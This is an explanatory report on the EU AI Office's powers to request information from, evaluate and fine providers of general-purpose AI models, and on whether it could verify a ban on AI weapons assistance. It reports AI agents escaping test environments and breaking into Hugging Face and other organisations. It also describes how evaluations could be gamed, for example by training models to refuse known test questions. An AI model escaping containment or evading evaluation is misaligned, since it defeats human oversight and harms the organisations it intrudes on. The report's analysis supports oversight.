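# The EU AI Office's powers to evaluate general-purpose AI models, and whether it could certify compliance with a ban on AI weapons assistance

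## What is the AI Office, and why might it be asked to certify anything?

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises the makers of large AI models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Its powers come from the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on AI. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information from these companies, test their models, order them to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine them. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over the most advanced AI. An international ban on AI help with weapons would need someone to check compliance, and the Office might be asked because it can already oblige foreign developers to open their models for testing. No such ban exists, and no law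 gives the Office a role in checking one.

### The AI Act and the models it covers

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Recital 1 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) restates its aims as improving the working of the single market and promoting trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The Omnibus, a package of amendments from July 2026, postponed several deadlines but not the start of enforcement against model makers. Most of the Act deals with AI systems, meaning finished products and services, and imposes stricter duties on riskier uses. It bans a few practices, sets strict requirements for a longer list of high-risk uses, and requires chatbots to identify themselves as machines.

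General-purpose AI models have their own chapter in the AI Act because one model can end up inside thousands of products. The European Commission's online text of *Article 3* defines such a model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream systems. The model behind a chatbot qualifies, but one that only reads X-rays would not. The definition applies whether the developer sells access to the model or gives it away. It excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before they reach the market.

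The Act's duties fall on the provider, the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act (2026), this covers providers of general-purpose models in the Union whether they are based there or in a third country. A public authority can also be a provider, but only if it places the model on the market. A ministry that builds a model for its own use and never supplies it to anyone does not meet the definition, which matters when the question is about states rather than companies.

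The law attaches heavier duties to general-purpose models that it classes as having systemic risk. Article 3 defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to "high-impact capabilities", has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread at scale. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown, so the standard rises as models improve. The impact on the market can come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

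Under Article 51 of the Act, in the Commission's July 2026 edition, a model can enter the systemic-risk class in two ways. It qualifies if technical tools and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A machine performing a billion billion of these every second would take about 116 days to reach that total. A model also qualifies if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, based on criteria in an annex such as the number of parameters, the size of the training data and the number of registered users.

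The 10^25 threshold is a rough proxy for a model's ability to help with weapons. Developers can count the computation used while training is still running, but they have to test a model to learn what it can do with a question about nerve agents. A model below the threshold could still help someone carry out a poisoning, while one well above it could refuse every dangerous request. The second route exists partly to cover dangerous models below the threshold, and the Commission must also adjust the thresholds when technical progress makes that necessary.

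Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will meet it, so the notice can arrive before training has finished. The provider may argue in the notice that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. It must show this itself, and if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the classification stands. If a provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model if it learns of it by other means. A provider whose model was designated under the annex criteria can ask for a reassessment, but no sooner than six months later and only for new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, subject to trade secrets.

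### What providers must do

Article 53 puts four duties on providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation, including the results of their own evaluations, ready for the AI Office. They must give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. The first two duties do not apply to providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights (the numbers that training produces), unless the model has systemic risk.

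Article 55 adds four more duties for that upper class, according to the text on the unofficial site artificialintelligenceact.eu. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. It must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders.

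Neither article mentions weapons, but the Commission interprets systemic risk as including them. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports the Commission as saying that providers of the most advanced models must address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Providers must assess and mitigate these risks, which is a weaker requirement than a ban. A company could comply fully with Article 55 and still offer a model that, on rare occasions, gives a determined user some real help with weapons.

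Most large providers meet these duties by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright and, for models with systemic risk, safety and security. In August 2025, the Commission and the member states' representatives confirmed that the code is an adequate tool for showing compliance. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories; X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed nothing. A provider that hasn't signed has the same duties and must prove by other adequate means that it meets them. According to Christoph, it can also expect more requests for information under the Commission's guidelines.

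### What the Office is in law

The AI Office has no legal existence of its own, unlike an agency such as the European Medicines Agency. The European Commission (2024) created it by a decision of 24 January 2024 and placed it inside one of its departments, the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology. Article 3 of the Act defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission and treats every reference to it as a reference to the Commission. A request or fine from the Office is therefore legally an act of the Commission. A certificate would be too, so other governments would trust it as much or as little as they trust the Commission as a whole.

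According to the European Commission, the Office both enforces the rules for general-purpose models and promotes an "innovative ecosystem" of AI in Europe. Its units include one for AI safety and one for excellence in AI and robotics.

The AI Board is an advisory body made up of one representative from each member state, one of whom chairs it. Under Article 65, the AI Office attends the Board's meetings without a vote, but it provides the secretariat and prepares the agenda. The Board does not run the Office, but the Office must consult it before evaluating a model, according to the text of Article 92 on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

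The scientific panel provides technical expertise through 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. No country may have more than three nationals on the panel, and at least 80 percent of members must come from the EU and its partner states in the European Free Trade Association and the European Economic Area, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Members may not take instructions from anyone and must publish a declaration of interests. The panel can vote by simple majority to send the Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level. The Commission can respond by demanding information, testing the model or classing it as one with systemic risk, and panel members can run these tests on its behalf. The European Commission lists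 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair, and the panel's special meeting on 9 October 2026 covered incidents of loss of control over models, the monitoring of models, and AI systems that improve themselves.

### The timetable

The Act applies in stages. Its prohibitions took effect in February 2025. The duties of Articles 53 and 55 followed on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes a year of "technical compliance dialogues" with providers about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission's powers to compel and to fine began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Commission says it will continue to use dialogues first, and use the new powers where dialogue proves insufficient.

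Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's answers to frequent questions (2025). SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives the same split between new and existing models. Developers replace their strongest models within months, so most of the models that matter for weapons are new enough to face enforcement now. The rules for high-risk systems, which make up much of the rest of the Act, apply later still, in December 2027 and August 2028, because the Omnibus postponed them.

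Days before enforcement began, Soares reports, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms in Europe, complained that Europe had stayed silent about the first autonomous intrusion on record. Nobody had asked the agent for help with an attack, so this was not weapons assistance in the usual sense, but it makes the cyber part of any ban harder to treat as hypothetical.

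### A ban, and the trouble with checking it at home

Weapons assistance means help from an AI model that makes a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber attack easier. Scientists have called for a ban on it. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers at a meeting in Beijing, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, proposed as a red line that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter launched during the United Nations General Assembly, urged governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Governments have concluded no such treaty. The existing conventions on biological and chemical weapons forbid the weapons but set no standard for what an AI model may explain to a user. The AI Act's list of illegal practices does not include weapons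 assistance either, although the Omnibus extended the list, from December 2026, to systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

If states agreed to ban AI weapons assistance, someone would have to judge who was complying. The natural first choice is each state's own AI institute, the government body that tests models. But the institute would be judging models from its own country's companies, and perhaps its own government's conduct. A finding of breach would reduce the company's sales and damage the state's reputation. Some institutes also answer to security bodies, which may have their own uses for the banned capability. France's institute, for example, works partly under the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security.

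Even an honest institute can have this problem, because what matters is how much another state can learn from its results. In an example with invented numbers, state B thinks it 70 percent likely that a model from state A respects the ban. An honest test clears 95 of every 100 models that comply and mistakenly clears 10 of every 100 that do not. If B trusts the test, a clean result raises its confidence to about 96 percent. But if B suspects home-state bias, a national authority's leniency toward its own state or companies, it might guess that A's institute would clear 80 of every 100 models that do not comply. The same clean result then raises B's confidence only to about 73 percent, which hardly justifies running the test. A cannot easily fix this by publishing everything, because the questions and answers in a good weapons test are themselves dangerous.

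An EU body might avoid the bias of a national institute judging its own country's companies. The Commission belongs to no single member state, and the scientific panel can include no more than three nationals of any one country, so no government can fill it. The Office can also compel a company to give access, where a foreign institute would have to ask. Christoph notes that the EU belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science alongside the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, which gives the Office contacts to build on. But the EU has AI companies of its own, including Mistral AI, so replacing a French evaluator with an EU one may only widen the group of companies it has reason to favor. The Office's authority covers companies that place models on the EU market, while a ban on weapons assistance would presumably also bind governments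 and their military laboratories.

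## What can the AI Office demand, and what happens if a provider refuses?

A provider that refuses to give the AI Office information or access to a model, or to make a change the Office has ordered, risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Office sent its first formal demands in late August 2026. By 4 December it had announced no proceedings or fines.

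The AI Office's powers come from Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act, which cover enforcement, monitoring, alerts from the scientific panel, requests for information, evaluations, measures, and the procedural rights of companies (listed by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Section 5*). The Commission fines model providers itself. Christoph contrasts this with EU data protection law, which 27 national authorities enforce. Critics accuse some of these authorities of having too few staff and applying the law inconsistently.

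### How a case begins

Most contact between the Office and providers is informal. The Act does not require companies to take part in the technical compliance dialogues, which the European Commission planned to intensify after August 2026.

A company that stays away from the dialogues is more likely to receive a formal letter. More than 30 recipients of the first requests for information had not taken part in the dialogues, according to a briefing on Mondaq, a site that carries legal commentary. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the Office had not sent requests to some developers because it had already held close dialogue with them.

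Outsiders can also prompt a case. Article 89 gives downstream providers, the firms that build products on someone else's model, a right to complain that the model's provider has broken Articles 53 to 55. The Commission opened a channel for these complaints on 31 July 2026 (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). For example, a firm could complain if it built a laboratory assistant on a purchased model and found that the model gave dangerous advice about pathogens. The Office can open an inquiry based on a complaint, though the complaint alone doesn't prove a breach. The Office has also launched a tool for whistleblowers, and the scientific panel can send it a qualified alert under Article 90.

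### The request for information

The first formal step is usually a request for information. *Article 91* allows the Commission to ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require a provider to keep, and for any other information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. For a model that might help with weapons, it could ask for the results of the provider's adversarial tests, the names of the outside testers it hired, or its records of serious incidents. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request, if it gives good reasons and needs the information for its tasks.

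The request must give its legal basis and purpose, list the information wanted, set a deadline, and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Article 91 sets no minimum deadline. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

The Office may ask for information to check compliance with the AI Act, but not with an international treaty banning AI weapons assistance. Many of the same documents would be relevant to both, since providers of models with systemic risk must already assess weapons risks. But if the treaty forbade something that the Act allows, the Office could not use Article 91 to investigate it unless the EU first changed the law.

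### Does a "simple" request bind the company?

The AI Office's first letters to providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) were headed "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. The heading is confusing because in EU competition law a company may ignore a "simple" request, though the Commission can fine it for a false answer. To force a reply, the Commission has to issue a formal decision.

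The AI Act makes the same distinction, but only for AI systems that the Office supervises directly under Article 75, such as a chatbot made by the same company as its underlying model. According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request about such a system, but risks a fine if it gives an incorrect or misleading answer.

Article 91, which covers the models themselves, provides for only one kind of request. The provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 lists failure to comply as a ground for a fine. Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen said that requests "will become mandatory" in August 2026, Agence Europe reported. An Article 91 request therefore binds the company whatever the letter is called, and the letter must state its legal basis, so the recipient can tell which rules apply.

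The title could still matter if the Commission tried to fine a company for not replying. The Commission would have to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the company could argue that the word "simple" led it to think a reply was optional. No court has ruled on this.

### Access to the model, and to the company's offices

If documents are not enough, the Commission can demand access to the model under Article 92 and test it. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a company that refuses. Before then, the Office depended on companies to give access voluntarily. In May 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to a similar offer, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. At that point, only the British AI Security Institute had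 tested Mythos directly.

Articles 91 to 93 don't let the Office search a model provider's premises. If a company withholds a document, the Office can fine it but can't use these articles to seize the document. According to Mondaq, the Office can inspect AI systems that it supervises directly, including by interviewing people and visiting premises. Because the makers of the leading models also sell their own chatbots, the Office might be able to inspect these companies through their chatbots. But the inspection would have to concern the chatbot, so it would be a doubtful way to look for a model that the company had never released.

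### Orders and commitments

The Commission can also tell a provider to change what it is doing. The European Commission's online text of *Article 93* speaks of a power to "request" measures, but a provider that ignores the request faces the same fine as one that withholds information. The Commission may request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU;
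- measures to reduce a risk, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at Union level;
- restriction of the model's sale, or its withdrawal or recall.

The list does not mention Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risk. If the Office thought a provider's safeguards against weapons assistance were too weak, it would normally have to test the model before it could order better ones. It could instead ask the provider to withdraw the model without testing it, since Article 93 does not require an evaluation first. But withdrawal is severe, and a court would probably ask why the Commission had not tested the model.

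Before requesting a measure, the Office may invite the provider to a structured dialogue. The Act provides for this dialogue, unlike the informal technical talks, and its result can be binding. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to the commitments procedure in competition law, in which a company promises to change its conduct and the regulator ends the case without finding an infringement.

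For example, a provider might promise to keep a filter on questions about toxins and have outsiders test it every three months. The Commission would get an enforceable promise within months, and the provider would avoid a finding against it. But the public might never learn whether the model had been giving dangerous help before the promise, and a state checking whether the company had respected a ban would need that information.

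### How large a fine can be

The European Commission's online text of *Article 101*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, sets the same ceiling for every kind of breach: 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year, or 15 million euros if that is more. The Commission can impose a fine if a provider intentionally or negligently:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
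- failed to comply with a request for information, or gave an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer;
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failed to give access to a model for an evaluation.

For a company with a turnover of 40 billion euros, the ceiling is 3 percent of that, or 1.2 billion. The 15 million euro ceiling applies only to companies with a turnover below 500 million, for which 3 percent would be less than 15 million. A start-up with sales of 100 million could therefore face a fine of up to 15 percent of its turnover. Fast-growing companies benefit because the ceiling is based on the preceding year's turnover. If a company's turnover rose from 10 billion euros in one year to 40 billion in the next, a fine imposed in the second year could not exceed 300 million.

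Some commentators give different ceilings. Christoph gives 1 percent of turnover or 7.5 million euros for companies that ignore a request or deny access. INNOQ's *Article 100*, an online summary of the Act, gives 7 percent or 30 million for withholding information. Neither ceiling is in Article 101. The percentages appear to come from Article 99, which covers other offences. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* lists Article 99 maximums of 7 percent for prohibited practices and 1 percent for incorrect or misleading information. Mondaq links the 1 percent ceiling to providers of AI systems that mislead national authorities or the bodies that assess their products.

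The maximum fine for refusing access is 3 percent of turnover, the same as for a breach that a test might expose, so a company with something to hide can't lower its maximum fine by refusing. A company with a turnover of 40 billion euros risks a fine of up to 1.2 billion either way. If the maximum for refusing were 1 percent, it could refuse the test and risk only 400 million.

When setting a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made under Article 93 or in the Code of Practice. Article 101 also mentions "periodic penalty payments", which in EU law usually means a sum that grows with each day of refusal. But it sets no rate for these payments, and its first paragraph authorizes only fines. The Commission may therefore lack a clear way to charge a company for each day it refuses access to a model.

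A fine also works only on a company that wants to keep selling in Europe or has assets there. Member states can collect payment at the Commission's request, but a developer that had left the EU market and had no European assets would have little reason to pay. The Office would also lose most of its authority over that developer's later models, because they would not be placed on the EU market.

### From suspicion to fine

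The European Commission's procedural regulation, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), sets the steps that lead to a fine. The Commission can request information, test models and request measures without opening proceedings. It opens proceedings under Article 5 of the regulation when it is considering a fine. A company that has received a request for information is not yet the subject of proceedings, although news reports often call both stages an "investigation".

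Even before it opens proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to one.

This would probably be the fastest way to stop the sale of a model that turned out to help with weapons. But the Commission would still need signs that the provider had broken the AI Act, which does not itself ban weapons assistance. Those signs might be that the provider tested the model carelessly or ignored a known risk. If the provider had tested it thoroughly and the danger was new, the Commission would probably have to rely on Article 93, which allows a withdrawal without an infringement.

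A company could also question whether the Commission has the power to order interim measures. Articles 91, 93 and 101 of the Act don't mention them. The Commission wrote them into the procedural regulation, but Article 101 authorizes it to adopt only "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fining proceedings. A company that had to take its main product off the market overnight would have good reason to argue that such an order goes beyond a procedural arrangement.

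Once proceedings are open, the Commission can close them by decision if it finds no grounds for a fine. If it wants to impose one, it must first send the company its preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to answer in writing, and can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline. Its answer may not exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence. In a dispute about how a model behaves across thousands of test questions, most of the argument would probably end up in those annexes.

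The company can ask to see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It gets the documents the findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential passages redacted. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the company named in advance can see the file without redactions, and they may not pass on what they read. The right of access does not cover the internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board or the scientific panel.

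These rules could cause problems in a case about weapons, because the evidence might include questions and answers that would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, and the company would need to see some of them to defend itself. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside experts. But under Article 8 of the regulation, that depends on whether disclosure would harm the party that submitted the document, and the article does not mention harm to the public. The Commission could try to protect its own test material as confidential or internal, though the company would argue that it could not properly answer the charge without it.

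The Commission can reopen a closed case. Under Article 6 of the regulation, it may do so if, for example, the company has broken its binding commitments, the measures did not work, the Commission relied on incomplete or misleading information, or the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. The last reason suits AI models well, because users may find new ways around a safeguard long after the Office has tested it.

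The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from when it stops. Each investigative step, such as a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time when a court is reviewing the Commission's decision. If a provider's breach ended on 1 March 2027 and the Commission sent a request on 1 March 2030, it would have until 1 March 2035 to impose a fine, and further steps could extend this to 1 March 2037 at the latest. Once the fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and some events restart or pause that period too.

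A company can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Court has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines under Article 101, which means it can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### The requests since August 2026

The Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq. The earlier date is more likely, since Mätzler's firm represents providers and 29 August was a Saturday.

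One set of requests went to developers of advanced models and covered security, independent external evaluation, and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data, and was for that summary and details of how they comply with copyright law.

Reports differ on whether the figure of 30 covers only the copyright letters. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* connects the same number with both copyright and safety. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, which may explain the difference. Perhaps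 a large group was asked about documentation and copyright, and a smaller group was also asked about safety. The Commission did not name the recipients at the time.

In October, the Commission identified two of them. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organizations. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the Euronews report, says the Office wrote to the companies after it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

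It is unclear how much the October requests asked about the incidents. Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the requests dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", which were also the subjects of the August letters. On 9 November, she said in Lisbon that on Friday, 6 November, the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the Commission's questions about the hacks to October. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports two requests to each company and dates the replies to 24 November. Most likely, the Office sent a general request by October and detailed questions about the incidents in November.

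The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved, and whether any had affected organizations in Europe. According to KultureGeek, it also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments since.

The scientific panel also played a part, although its exact role is uncertain. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that at the panel's special meeting on 9 October, Virkkunen cited loss-of-control incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organizations that test models. It also reports that the Office sent its requests on the panel's advice. That advice can't explain the August letters, which came before the meeting. The reports don't mention a qualified alert or a formal request from the panel under Article 91, so the panel may simply have given the Office ordinary advice.

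Virkkunen's explanation of the November questions shows the limits of relying on companies to report. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the Office, as the Act requires, but the Office had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, ECO reports. An inspector checking a ban on weapons assistance would face the same difficulty. If a company doesn't notice that a user got help with a toxin, it can't report the case or disclose it in response to a request for information.

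The questions reported so far concern agents that attacked computer systems by themselves, and none is specifically about chemical or biological weapons. According to cash.ch, Virkkunen said in October that the current risks were mainly in cybersecurity, but warned that more capable models could later be used to develop biological weapons. The August questions about external evaluation may have brought in some information about these weapons, since biological and chemical risks count as systemic risks.

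### Planned proceedings, and a dispute over the law

On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the plans, reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, or in January at the latest. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

This would be about as fast as the Commission moved under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Christoph notes that the Commission opened its first proceedings, against X, within months of the law beginning to apply to the largest platforms, but that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. A fine for OpenAI or Anthropic before late 2027 would be quick by that standard.

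The two companies have a serious defence, because the Act excludes research and prototype models and the incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies at all. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told reporters that the Office would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

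That argument is open to challenge. The Act's obligations depend on whether a company has placed a model on the market, and it is not obvious that anyone has done so when a model breaks out of a test. The Commission's position would be stronger if the model, or a version of it, was already on sale in Europe at the time. Bloomberg's sources mention another argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during the companies' internal research. Any fine would then be for neglecting their duties as providers, with the attack as evidence.

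The timing may also help the companies. The attack on Hugging Face took place in July 2026, when OpenAI already had duties under the Act but the Commission could not yet enforce them. The Commission could fine a failure that continued after 2 August, such as an inadequate risk assessment left uncorrected. It may not be able to fine a failure that had ended by then, because EU law generally does not allow retroactive penalties.

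The dispute matters for weapons assistance because a developer learns what a model can do with a pathogen or a nerve agent during testing, often months before release. If the Act does not cover that period, the Office could investigate a dangerous model once the company sells it, but might have no right to ask about one the company uses only internally.

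## How would the AI Office test a model for weapons assistance?

The AI Office would test a model under Article 92 of the AI Act, which gives it a right of access to the model. A provider that refuses access risks a fine. Office staff, or experts appointed by the Commission, would try to get the model to give the prohibited help, whereas a request for information yields only the provider's own account. Virkkunen said in Lisbon in November that the Commission always starts with requests for information and could go on to open investigations, according to ECO. Nobody had publicly reported an Article 92 evaluation by early December 2026, but the article doesn't require the Commission to announce one, so one could have begun without the public knowing.

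### When the Office may open an evaluation

Article 92, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model. The first is to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information the Office has gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes this as how the Office can escalate when a provider's answers fall short. The second, for models with systemic risk, is to investigate that risk at Union level, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The words "in particular" allow the Office to act without an alert, and on this ground it doesn't have to ask for documents first.

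A suspicion about weapons fits the systemic-risk ground better, because the Office would want to know what the model can do, regardless of the provider's paperwork. But that ground covers only models in the systemic-risk class. If a smaller model seemed to give too much information about toxins, the Office would first have to designate it as a systemic-risk model or else rely on the compliance ground, which for smaller models mostly concerns documentation and copyright. The Office could still test whether the evaluation results in the provider's documentation were accurate, though a court might find that a weak reason for a weapons test.

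The Office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model. It doesn't need the Board's agreement, and Article 92 sets no deadline for the Board's reply. Representatives of all 27 member states would therefore hear of a planned test before it began. If the provider is headquartered in the EU, they would include its home state's representative.

The Office may then hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it asks for access. Under Article 92, the dialogue covers the provider's internal testing, its safeguards against systemic risk, and its other procedures for reducing that risk. In a weapons case, the Office could learn which filters stand between the user and the model, and which versions of the model exist. Without that knowledge, it might ask for access to the wrong version. The dialogue is optional, and skipping it would give the provider less time to prepare.

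### The access decision

The Commission's request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing. Article 2 of the Commission's procedural regulation adds that the decision must specify which technical means, tools and components the provider must give access to, and on what conditions. The decision may also set minimum technical requirements for speed and volume. Without these terms, a provider could obey the order and still make the test impractical. If evaluators wanted 10,000 runs and the provider's interface handled one a minute, the test would take about a week running nonstop.

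The regulation names several kinds of access, and each would let evaluators learn something different about weapons assistance:

- Through an API, the interface by which software sends requests to a model, they can ask questions and read the answers, much as a paying customer can.
- Internal access could reach versions that only the provider's staff use, such as one without the filters that block dangerous requests.
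- With the source code, they can read how the provider's software handles a request before and after the model sees it.
- With the weights, they can run the model on their own machines and train it a little further, to see whether abilities come back that the provider had taught it to withhold.
- Access to the hosting infrastructure would let them check that the model under test is the one that customers get.
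- They may also inspect and modify the state of the system while the model is working, which means looking at the computation behind a refusal.

The AI Office's access may be as broad as the access the provider gives its own employees. The provider must also make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. But the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and a provider that wanted to withhold its weights would rely on that phrase.

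A model may refuse a request for help with weapons because it doesn't know how to help, or because training and filters hold it back. Both refusals look the same through an API. If the model lacks the knowledge, clever phrasing won't produce it. If it has the knowledge, a user may later find a way past the safeguards, or a thief may copy the weights and strip the safeguards out. The Office would therefore have good reason to test the model with its safeguards off, so that it could tell the two cases apart.

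The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, commented on the draft of these rules in April 2026. It argued that the depth of access significantly affects how rigorous an evaluation is and how far others can trust its findings.

Deep access creates a security problem, however. If the Commission held a copy of a leading model's weights, it would have to guard them as well as the developer does. Testing on the provider's own machines avoids that risk but may let the provider watch the tests.

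The procedural regulation lets the Commission require a provider to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the Commission's questions could train the next version of its model to refuse exactly those questions, which would make the test worthless the second time. The provider could also learn from the questions which kinds of help the Commission was worried about.

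The rule against logging the tests has drawbacks. Providers use logs to detect misuse, and a provider accused of selling a dangerous model would want them in order to dispute the result. The Commission would need to keep its own complete record. It would also need to check that logging was really off, which it could hardly do through an API alone. Access to the hosting infrastructure would help.

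### Who does the testing

The Commission can have its own staff evaluate a model or appoint independent experts. Under Article 4 of the procedural regulation, it can publish a call for expressions of interest and keep a standing list of suitable experts, from which it may later choose without a new selection procedure. That would save weeks if the scientific panel sent an urgent alert. The Commission can also appoint members of the panel directly, or buy evaluation services under the EU's procurement rules.

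An appointed expert must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Article 3 requires the Commission to consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and earlier appointments to evaluate models for the Commission. The regulation doesn't say that such contracts disqualify an expert. A strict rule against them would be hard to apply, because people usually learn to test the strongest models by working for, or with, the companies that make them.

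The listed factors do not include ties to governments, so a specialist on loan from a member state's defence ministry could satisfy all of them. This may be a small gap under the AI Act, which is about companies, but under an international ban other states would certainly ask about such ties.

Experts must declare their interests, commit to keeping sensitive information confidential and maintain security protocols for as long as they serve. The Commission must look at those protocols before it appoints anyone. The provider may object to an expert, giving reasons, but can't veto the choice. The Commission may dismiss an expert who fails to keep information secure or whose independence is in serious doubt. It may also dismiss an expert if the provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" in its objection that the expert doesn't meet the criteria, which will be difficult for an outsider to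 prove.

### Testers whom the provider hires

An external evaluator does similar work for the provider, which engages it as part of its own duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. The provider can use the results to show the Office that it has met this duty. The Office doesn't choose the evaluator and has no contract with it. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), which invited specialists to discuss standards for external evaluators, stated that the discussion would not cover the requirements for the scientific panel or for the experts appointed under Article 92.

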